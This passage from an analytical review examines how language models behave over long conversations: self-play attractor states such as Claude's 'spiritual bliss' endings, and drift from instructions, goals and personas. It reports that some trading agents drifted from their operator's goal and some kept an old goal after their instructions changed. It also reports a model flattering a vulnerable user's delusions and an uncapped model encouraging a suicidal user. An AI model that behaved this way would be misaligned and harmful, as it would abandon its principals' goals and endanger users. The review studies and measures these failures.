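An attractor has to draw in conversations that start outside it, keep them there, and bring them back after a small disturbance. Separate endpoints alone do not show this, because if a model used the same distinctive style in every message, its conversations would be in their own region from the first reply.

Ko and Geiping observe that self-play trajectories start in a shared region and separate over the turns. This counts against a constant style only if the separation continues after the first replies. Six of their eight models have exactly the same spread across topics at turn 1, which suggests that the first point in the trajectory is the fixed opening message rather than a reply. If so, a constant style would also produce a shared start, followed by a jump at the first reply.

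The trait ratings show more clearly that the debates changed as they went on. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. This is a trend across all the models and isn't evidence that each one settles into a different state.

In Ko and Geiping's controls, the models still separated when both participants had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned positions did not cause the separation. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds, and a different embedding model gave broadly the same geometry. The results are therefore reproducible, but a constant style in each model would also produce them.

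Convergence is more doubtful. If conversations with different openings end up in the same region, the differences between topics should shrink. They shrank in Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but in the other five models the variance across topics grew by factors of 1.3 to 2.6. An attractor can be a large region, as Ko and Geiping suggest, but we would then need evidence that conversations enter that region and stay there.

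Running conversations for a fixed number of turns cannot show that they stay in a regime. If a conversation enters a regime at turn 10 and has a 3% chance of leaving on each later turn, it still has a 54% chance of staying until turn 30. A conversation may also be in a brief phase when it reaches the turn limit. In the informal survey *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, Aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) let copies of the same model talk for 30 turns. One Claude Opus 4.5 conversation reached the limit shortly after one copy claimed to be a human facilitator. A commenter on the post noted that the other copy had replied with a question, so the conversation would probably have moved on. One of the authors replied that they had seen such a claim only once.

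Hardly any of these studies disturb a conversation and then check whether it returns to its earlier pattern. Mixed play comes closest, but it replaces one participant for the whole debate, which changes the system's update rule rather than just its current state. A direct test would insert an unrelated message at turn 20 of a self-play conversation, let both copies continue, and measure how long the earlier pattern takes to return. Inserting the same message at turn 2 would show how much of that return is just how the model responds to any such message.

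Some studies also use the term "attractor" without any iteration. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection and, at the end of each, asked which part of it was "most alive right now". The answers formed five clusters. A simple classifier predicted the cluster from the conversation with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If guessing were right 30% of the time, this kappa would mean about 65% accuracy.

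Each conversation produced one answer, which was not fed back to the model, so the clusters show only that context affects how the model answers this question. For example, about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster consisted of sensual answers. A reader objected that the wording of the request may have created the clusters and suggested repeating the experiment with a very different question. Bricknell presents the result as a starting point and proposes testing whether a cluster affects the next turn, which would begin to address the dynamics.

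### "Spiritual bliss" and what replaced it

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's safety and behavior. It describes 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of the model. In 90–100% of them, the copies were soon discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

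Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. For example, Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of conversations went through the whole progression, but in the system card that figure refers to the early turn to philosophy. Anthropic wrote that "most" conversations reached the spiritual themes.

In automated safety audits, where the model had a specific task or role, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. One of these conversations began with a request about building a criminal network, so conversations with very different openings can fall into the basin. When the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and gratitude but before the spiritual part. The long blissful endings therefore depended on a rule that forced the copies to keep replying. Removing the end-of-text token from a Markov chain has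 a similar effect, because the chain then generates more text where it could have stopped.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a model it released only to selected partners for cyberdefense. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models, with different wordings of an instruction to act freely. Both the subject and the ending depended on the model:

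| Model | Most common subject | Typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | performative aspects of the exchange (46%) | single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | circular discussion of why the conversation cannot end (55%) |

The bliss ending did not occur in models from the 4.5 generation onward. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 in Opus 4.1 to 0.2 in Opus 4.5, and was 37 in Mythos Preview.

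Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself (50%), the same habit that set it apart in Ko and Geiping's debates. The two experiments used different openings, topics and methods of analysis, so their agreement is good evidence that the habit comes from the model. It does not show whether the habit is an attractor or a constant style, since a model might talk about the conversation from its first message.

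Conversations between other developers' models end differently. In the survey by Aryaj and colleagues, two copies of GPT-5.2 drifted into engineering, exchanging improved versions of a "Growth Contract" and requests for details that neither had. All these endings come from conversations limited to 30 turns. An exchange of single emoji looks like a nearly fixed point, in which each message is a likely reply to the one before, but nobody has shown how long it would last.

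### Explaining the bliss state

One explanation is that small biases accumulate through repetition. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander compares the conversations to repeatedly copying an image with an AI model, where a bias too small to notice in one copy accumulates until the image is a caricature. As Ko and Geiping summarize the idea, each model in a conversation returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies.

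As a simple model of this account, suppose each reply has 0.9 times the spirituality of the previous message, plus 1. Starting from 0, the level is 1 after one reply, 6.5 after ten and 9.6 after thirty, and it approaches 10 from any starting point. If the partner's messages always had level 0, every reply would have level 1. The account therefore predicts a gradual build-up, a slight tendency toward spirituality in single replies, and a much weaker effect with a neutral partner. The phases in Claude Opus 4's conversations fit the gradual build-up. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025), Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls that basically all the conversations he read followed the same course.

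Amplification does not explain why the bias is toward bliss rather than, say, engineering. Perhaps Anthropic's training gave Claude a persona that is warm, curious and open about its own nature, and two copies bring this out in each other. If so, changing the persona should change how the conversations end, even if the pretraining text stays the same, and traces of the persona should appear in the first message. The disappearance of bliss in the 4.5 generation fits this account, as do openings in which Claude Opus 4 asks its partner about consciousness. But the generations may also differ in their pretraining text, so comparing them does not show whether the persona caused the change.

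If the cause lies in that text instead, such as in stories about AI systems waking up or in spiritual dialogues, models from different companies should have similar endings because they learn from much of the same material. The tendency should also appear before they are trained as assistants. The differences between Claude, GPT-5.2 and Grok are evidence that shared text isn't the complete explanation, though it may still supply the material a persona draws on.

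One of the survey's authors proposes a different role for the original training. A long conversation without a user is unlike anything in the assistant training, so the model may fall back on habits it learned earlier as a plain text predictor, such as repeating itself. This explanation fits the models in the survey that ended in word-for-word repetition better than it fits Claude Mythos Preview, which usually stayed coherent while discussing why it could not stop.

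Comparing saved versions of one model from different points in its assistant training would better distinguish these accounts, because the original text stays the same. The survey did this for OLMo, an open model, and its author reports that early versions repeated tokens and later ones became more coherent. A reader measured how far each transcript file could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. For the 32-billion-parameter model, four files labeled with the same early training step had compression ratios from 17 to 54. Versions from later stages had ratios of 15 to 17, consistent with the author's report. But the ratios at a single step varied threefold, so such a comparison needs many conversations per version to show when an ending appears or what causes it.

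## Drift from instructions, goals and personas in long conversations

Drift is a gradual departure, during a conversation, from an instruction, goal or persona set at its start. For example, a chatbot told to answer in French may slip into English, an agent told to maximize profit may start to pursue another goal, or a businesslike assistant may take on a different character. Two copies of a model talking to each other can also end up far from where they began, but this section covers conversations in which a user or a task adds something new at every turn. If drift grew without limit, every long conversation would eventually fail, so it is important to know whether drift levels off, at what level, and what lowers that level.

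### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it does. They measure what they call context drift by comparing a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. If the two models give the next token $y$ the probabilities $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ at turn $t$, their divergence is

$$D_t=\sum_y q_t(y)\,\ln\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

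It is zero if the models agree exactly. If the test model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, it is 0.37. Dongre and colleagues then describe how the divergence changes from turn to turn:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is a systematic tendency, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of an intervention such as a reminder. If $g_t$ lowers the divergence when it is high and raises it when it is low, the divergence fluctuates around an equilibrium $D^*$.

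In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage repeatedly as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while later turns asked for conflicting changes, such as a personal anecdote. Over eight turns, the running average of the divergence settled near 15.0 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. In a second experiment, models played customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline service conversations, and the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's rating of their behavior rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

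To estimate the equilibria, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence, $D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$, which is zero at $D^*=-a/b$:

| Model | Reminders | Slope $b$ | $R^2$ | Fitted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
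| Llama-3.1-8B | no | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

The paper interprets the negative slopes as a restoring force and reports that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium. But the fitted equilibrium for the 70B model rose.

### What a negative slope shows

A negative slope can appear without any restoring force. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent random draw from the same distribution, so the current divergence has no influence on the next. After an unusually high draw, the next one is still probably lower, because most draws are. The regression then gives a slope of −1 and an $R^2$ of 0.5, apart from sampling error, and its "equilibrium" is the mean of the distribution. The table's results for Llama-3.1-70B without reminders match this almost exactly.

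A short random walk tends to produce a negative slope even though it has no equilibrium. If a walk has three steps, each up or down by 1 with equal probability, two of the eight possible walks have a slope of 0, four have −1 and two have −2, so the average is −1. The bias shrinks as the walk gets longer, but the average slope is still clearly negative with seven steps. Each of the six rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report is a value that seven data points can produce, which suggests that each fit uses a single run of eight turns or an average of such runs.

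The last row of the table has a further problem. The fitted line implies

$$D_{t+1}-D^*=(1+b)(D_t-D^*),$$

and with $b=-2.44$ a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 and then 2.07. Taken literally, the fixed point at 17.6 repels, so the fit that supposedly shows reminders lowering a stable equilibrium describes an unstable one. The number 17.6 may still be a fair summary of the average level, because $-a/b$ stays close to the mean divergence unless a run ends far from where it began. But it is no evidence of what keeps the divergence there.

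Dongre and colleagues also state a bound on $d_t$, the distance between the divergence at turn $t$ and its equilibrium. If the noise never exceeds $\epsilon$ and the interventions have an average strength of $\bar\delta$, then for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

$$d_t\le\lambda^t d_0+\frac{\epsilon-\bar\delta}{1-\lambda}.$$

When reminders outweigh the noise, the last term is negative, and after enough turns the bound would require a distance below zero. In this model a reminder at every turn moves the equilibrium, but the bound wrongly treats each reminder as shrinking the distance from the old one. If deviations shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per turn, a reminder of strength $\delta$ at every turn lowers the equilibrium by $\delta/(1-\lambda)$ and doesn't change the size of the noise around it. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\delta=2$, the equilibrium falls by 4. A single reminder leaves the divergence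 2 lower at first, 1 lower a turn later and 0.5 lower the turn after that, and soon has almost no effect. With slopes near −1, $\lambda$ is near zero, and the effect would be nearly gone after one turn. Dongre and colleagues observed an immediate drop after most reminders, and in some cases drift resumed later.

The measurements of GPT-4.1 against itself are also inconsistent. Two copies of a model that read the same text should have a divergence of zero, but the paper's text gives a value below 0.05, a figure caption gives about 0.7, and the fitted equilibrium is 1.8. The first value is for ten turns and the others are for the eight-turn task, but that can hardly explain the gap, since individual turns deviate from the fitted line by up to 5.8. Either the copies read different conversations or the measurement is very noisy. The Llama models' divergences are far above this noise, but the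 fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is about as large as the typical scatter in GPT-4.1's fit.

The divergence may also be an unreliable measure of drift. Both models read the same conversation, so the divergence doesn't change if they drift in the same way. It can be high without any drift if the two models write in very different styles from the start. A steady value of 15 could just be the usual distance between Llama and GPT-4.1.

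The data show only that divergence from GPT-4.1 did not grow explosively over about eight turns, and that reminders helped somewhat in τ-bench. Eight turns are too few to tell a plateau from slow growth. For Llama-3.1-70B, the scatter around the fitted line has a standard deviation of 4.3. A steady rise of 0.2 per turn would add only 1.4 over eight turns, too little to see in that noise, but it would add 40 over 200 turns. As with self-play, one would have to disturb a conversation and see whether it returns to its usual level.

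### Fading instructions and early wrong turns

An older explanation of drift is that the model attends less and less to its instructions. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt (the instruction a developer places before the conversation). To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a probe question and scored the answer with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

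Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B on average followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could pick up only from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues called this instruction drift.

They then tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B. This share stayed roughly level while the model was writing and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would fall smoothly no matter who wrote the text. A 100-token prompt, for example, would get 10% after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000. So text length cannot be the whole cause, and the partner's words seem to matter more than the model's own.

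Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, based on a theorem about a model without feed-forward blocks. Tokens that the model generates stay within the narrow cone of directions that contains the prompt's vectors, while a user's tokens can point elsewhere and widen the cone. The theorem describes where the vectors can lie but does not derive the attention weights. The measurements show only that attention to the prompt and compliance with it fell together. The models tested date from 2023, so their rate of drift is weak evidence about current models.

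Performance drops much earlier when a user reveals a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, a school problem about making 60 snowballs became five messages, one of which mentioned that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop.

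Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times. The score at the 90th percentile of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

This process differs from slow drift. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across two turns was enough to cause the loss, and splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer when new information arrives. The translation results support this explanation. The two models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole, because later sentences seldom make earlier translations wrong.

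*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and rejects loss of ability as the cause. The small fall at the 90th percentile is compatible with this explanation, since the models could often still do the task. In dynamical terms, these conversations branch early, and the first wrong answer stays in the context.

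### How strongly does the past hold a model?

Behavior that stays in a model's context may make the same behavior more likely later. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this with a two-state Markov chain, in which each answer either shows a given behavior or does not. They studied refusals, sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user against the facts) and factual errors, using 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset.

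The chain's second eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, minus 1. The influence of the starting state is multiplied by this factor each turn, and $\lambda_2$ is 0 when the last answer has no influence on the next. On one set of harmful requests, three open models stayed in refusal with probability 0.90 and in compliance with probability 0.67, so $\lambda_2=0.57$. At these rates, a streak of refusals lasts ten turns on average and a streak of compliance lasts three. Yet after ten turns, the starting state changes the probability of refusal by only about 0.4 percentage points. Factual errors were much less persistent, with $\lambda_2$ near 0.12.

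Much of this persistence may come from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a run of similar harmful requests will produce a run of refusals even in a model with no memory. When they shuffled the questions, $\lambda_2$ for refusals fell from nearly 0.6 to between 0.04 and 0.09. A model with no memory would show the same fall, though they interpret it as a loss of carryover in incoherent conversations.

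They also ran a test that controls for this, using Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller set of questions, by comparing answers to the same question after different preceding behavior. Calculated from the staying probabilities they report, $\lambda_2$ is 0.17 and 0.05 for the two sets of harmful requests, 0.20 and 0.13 for sycophancy, and 0.03 for factual errors. Preceding behavior seems to matter, but far less than the main results suggest.

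Simhi and colleagues connect persistence to the model's internal states. They averaged the states at the start of answers with and without a behavior and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 for factual errors, and across models and datasets it correlated with the Markov measure (0.78). They call this a "geometric trap". But when they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared while the angles hardly changed, so a wide angle is not enough to make a behavior persist. The angle may only reflect how differently a refusal and an answer begin.

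Starting the same model from two different histories is a more direct way to look for a trap. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with agents that manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt sets the goal of maximizing profit, while stakeholders send messages pressing the agent to reduce emissions. If the agent invests its whole budget, the drift score is the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

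GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps from a clean start, while the newer models hardly drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, generally further than before, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the original goal. The outcome for Qwen3-235B depended on the starting state, as it would with two basins of attraction, whereas GPT-5.1 ended in the same place from both starts. Ten steps from a single drifted history are too few to establish a basin, but a larger experiment of this kind could.

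Agents can also inherit drift from their own earlier actions. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before Menon and colleagues rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Some of the measured drift comes from the stock portfolio rather than the text, because the portfolio is also part of the system's state and carries earlier purchases forward. When the goal changed after GPT-4o-mini had run 32 steps, most of the models that took over put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited, so their drift scores stayed high. Wording also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included existing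 holdings.

There is less evidence on longer runs. Arike and colleagues followed agents in the trading simulation they built for *Technical Report* (2025) for more than 100,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that they judged the simulation too simple to measure drift in models of that strength. A low drift score in this simulation does not show that an agent would keep to its goal through days of varied work.

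### Personas that follow the user

Persona drift is a departure from a model's usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied it in three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the mean of these role activations to the model's default activations. A reply with a low value on this axis is far from the model's usual character.

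They then used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their default during coding and writing tasks, but moved steadily away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Qwen 3 32B began with cautious answers about its own awareness and ended by calling the user, whose relatives were worried, "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

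An embedding of the latest user message predicted the reply's position on the axis, with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77, but barely predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the previous position. A model that only followed each message would produce this pattern, because similar messages in a row would leave little change to predict. However, the messages also depend on the earlier conversation. Sending the same message at turn 2 and at turn 15 would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the conversation's history.

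If this reading is right, persona drift resembles a ball in a valley that the user keeps moving. The drift levels off when the user stops pushing, at a level that depends on the subject. In one conversation, the drift reversed. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which moved it far from its default. It came back over a series of ordinary requests for explanations, and then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. They describe this as an "Assistant attractor", but here the user's requests caused the return.

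When Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, models further from the default assistant persona complied more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Changing the state or only the noise

During generation, the state is the context. An intervention can edit the context, change how the model computes its reply from it, or change only the random draw that picks each token. Lowering the temperature changes only the draw. When GPT-4o received a complete instruction, lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=0$ cut the gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 to 2.8 points. When the instruction arrived in pieces, the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at $T=0$.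 Reducing randomness does not remove an early wrong answer from the context, just as adding randomness did not remove the repeated text that keeps GPT-2 in a loop.

Reminders do change the state, but they only add to it. Laban and Hayashi tested two kinds, one that repeated all earlier information at every turn and one that restated everything once at the end. The average scores on four tasks were:

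| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| complete, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| all pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| one piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| one piece per turn, everything repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| one piece per turn, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows are the most informative pair. In both, the latest message to the model contains all the pieces, but in the last row the old conversation is still there too. With it present, GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. This supports Laban and Hayashi's advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask for a summary of the requirements and take it to a new conversation. Starting again replaces the state, including the old messages that a reminder would leave in place. The summary must leave out the mistaken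 assumptions, or the new conversation will contain them too.

Other methods change how the model processes the text, not the text itself. Li and colleagues proposed "split-softmax", which raises the share $\pi$ of attention on the system prompt to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32%. They compared it with repeating the system prompt, at settings that lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by about the same amount. Split-softmax kept Llama 2 70B closer to its instructions in early rounds, but repetition worked better in later ones. The benefit from extra attention is some evidence for their explanation of drift, though extra attention would probably help whatever the cause.

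Activation capping, the method of Lu and colleagues, acts directly on the residual stream. If $h$ is the vector at one position and $v$ the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, the method replaces $h$ by

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

With a threshold of $\tau=5$, a vector's component along the axis becomes 5 if it was 2, but stays the same if it was 7. Lu and colleagues did this at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that impose a bad persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts.

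Those prompts impose a persona all at once, so the 60% does not measure drift. The evidence on drift is a few replayed conversations in which capping kept the replies restrained, including one where the uncapped Llama had encouraged a suicidal user. The replays reused messages that the original user had written in reply to the uncapped model. A user talking to the capped model would have received different answers and might have written different messages. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can apply it.

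Training changes the rule for every later conversation. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a model that sees the complete instruction to teach a copy of itself that receives the instruction over several turns. In four families of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this restored multi-turn performance to between 92% and 100% of the single-turn level. Feeding a model its own text therefore does not inevitably cause the loss that Laban and Hayashi measured.
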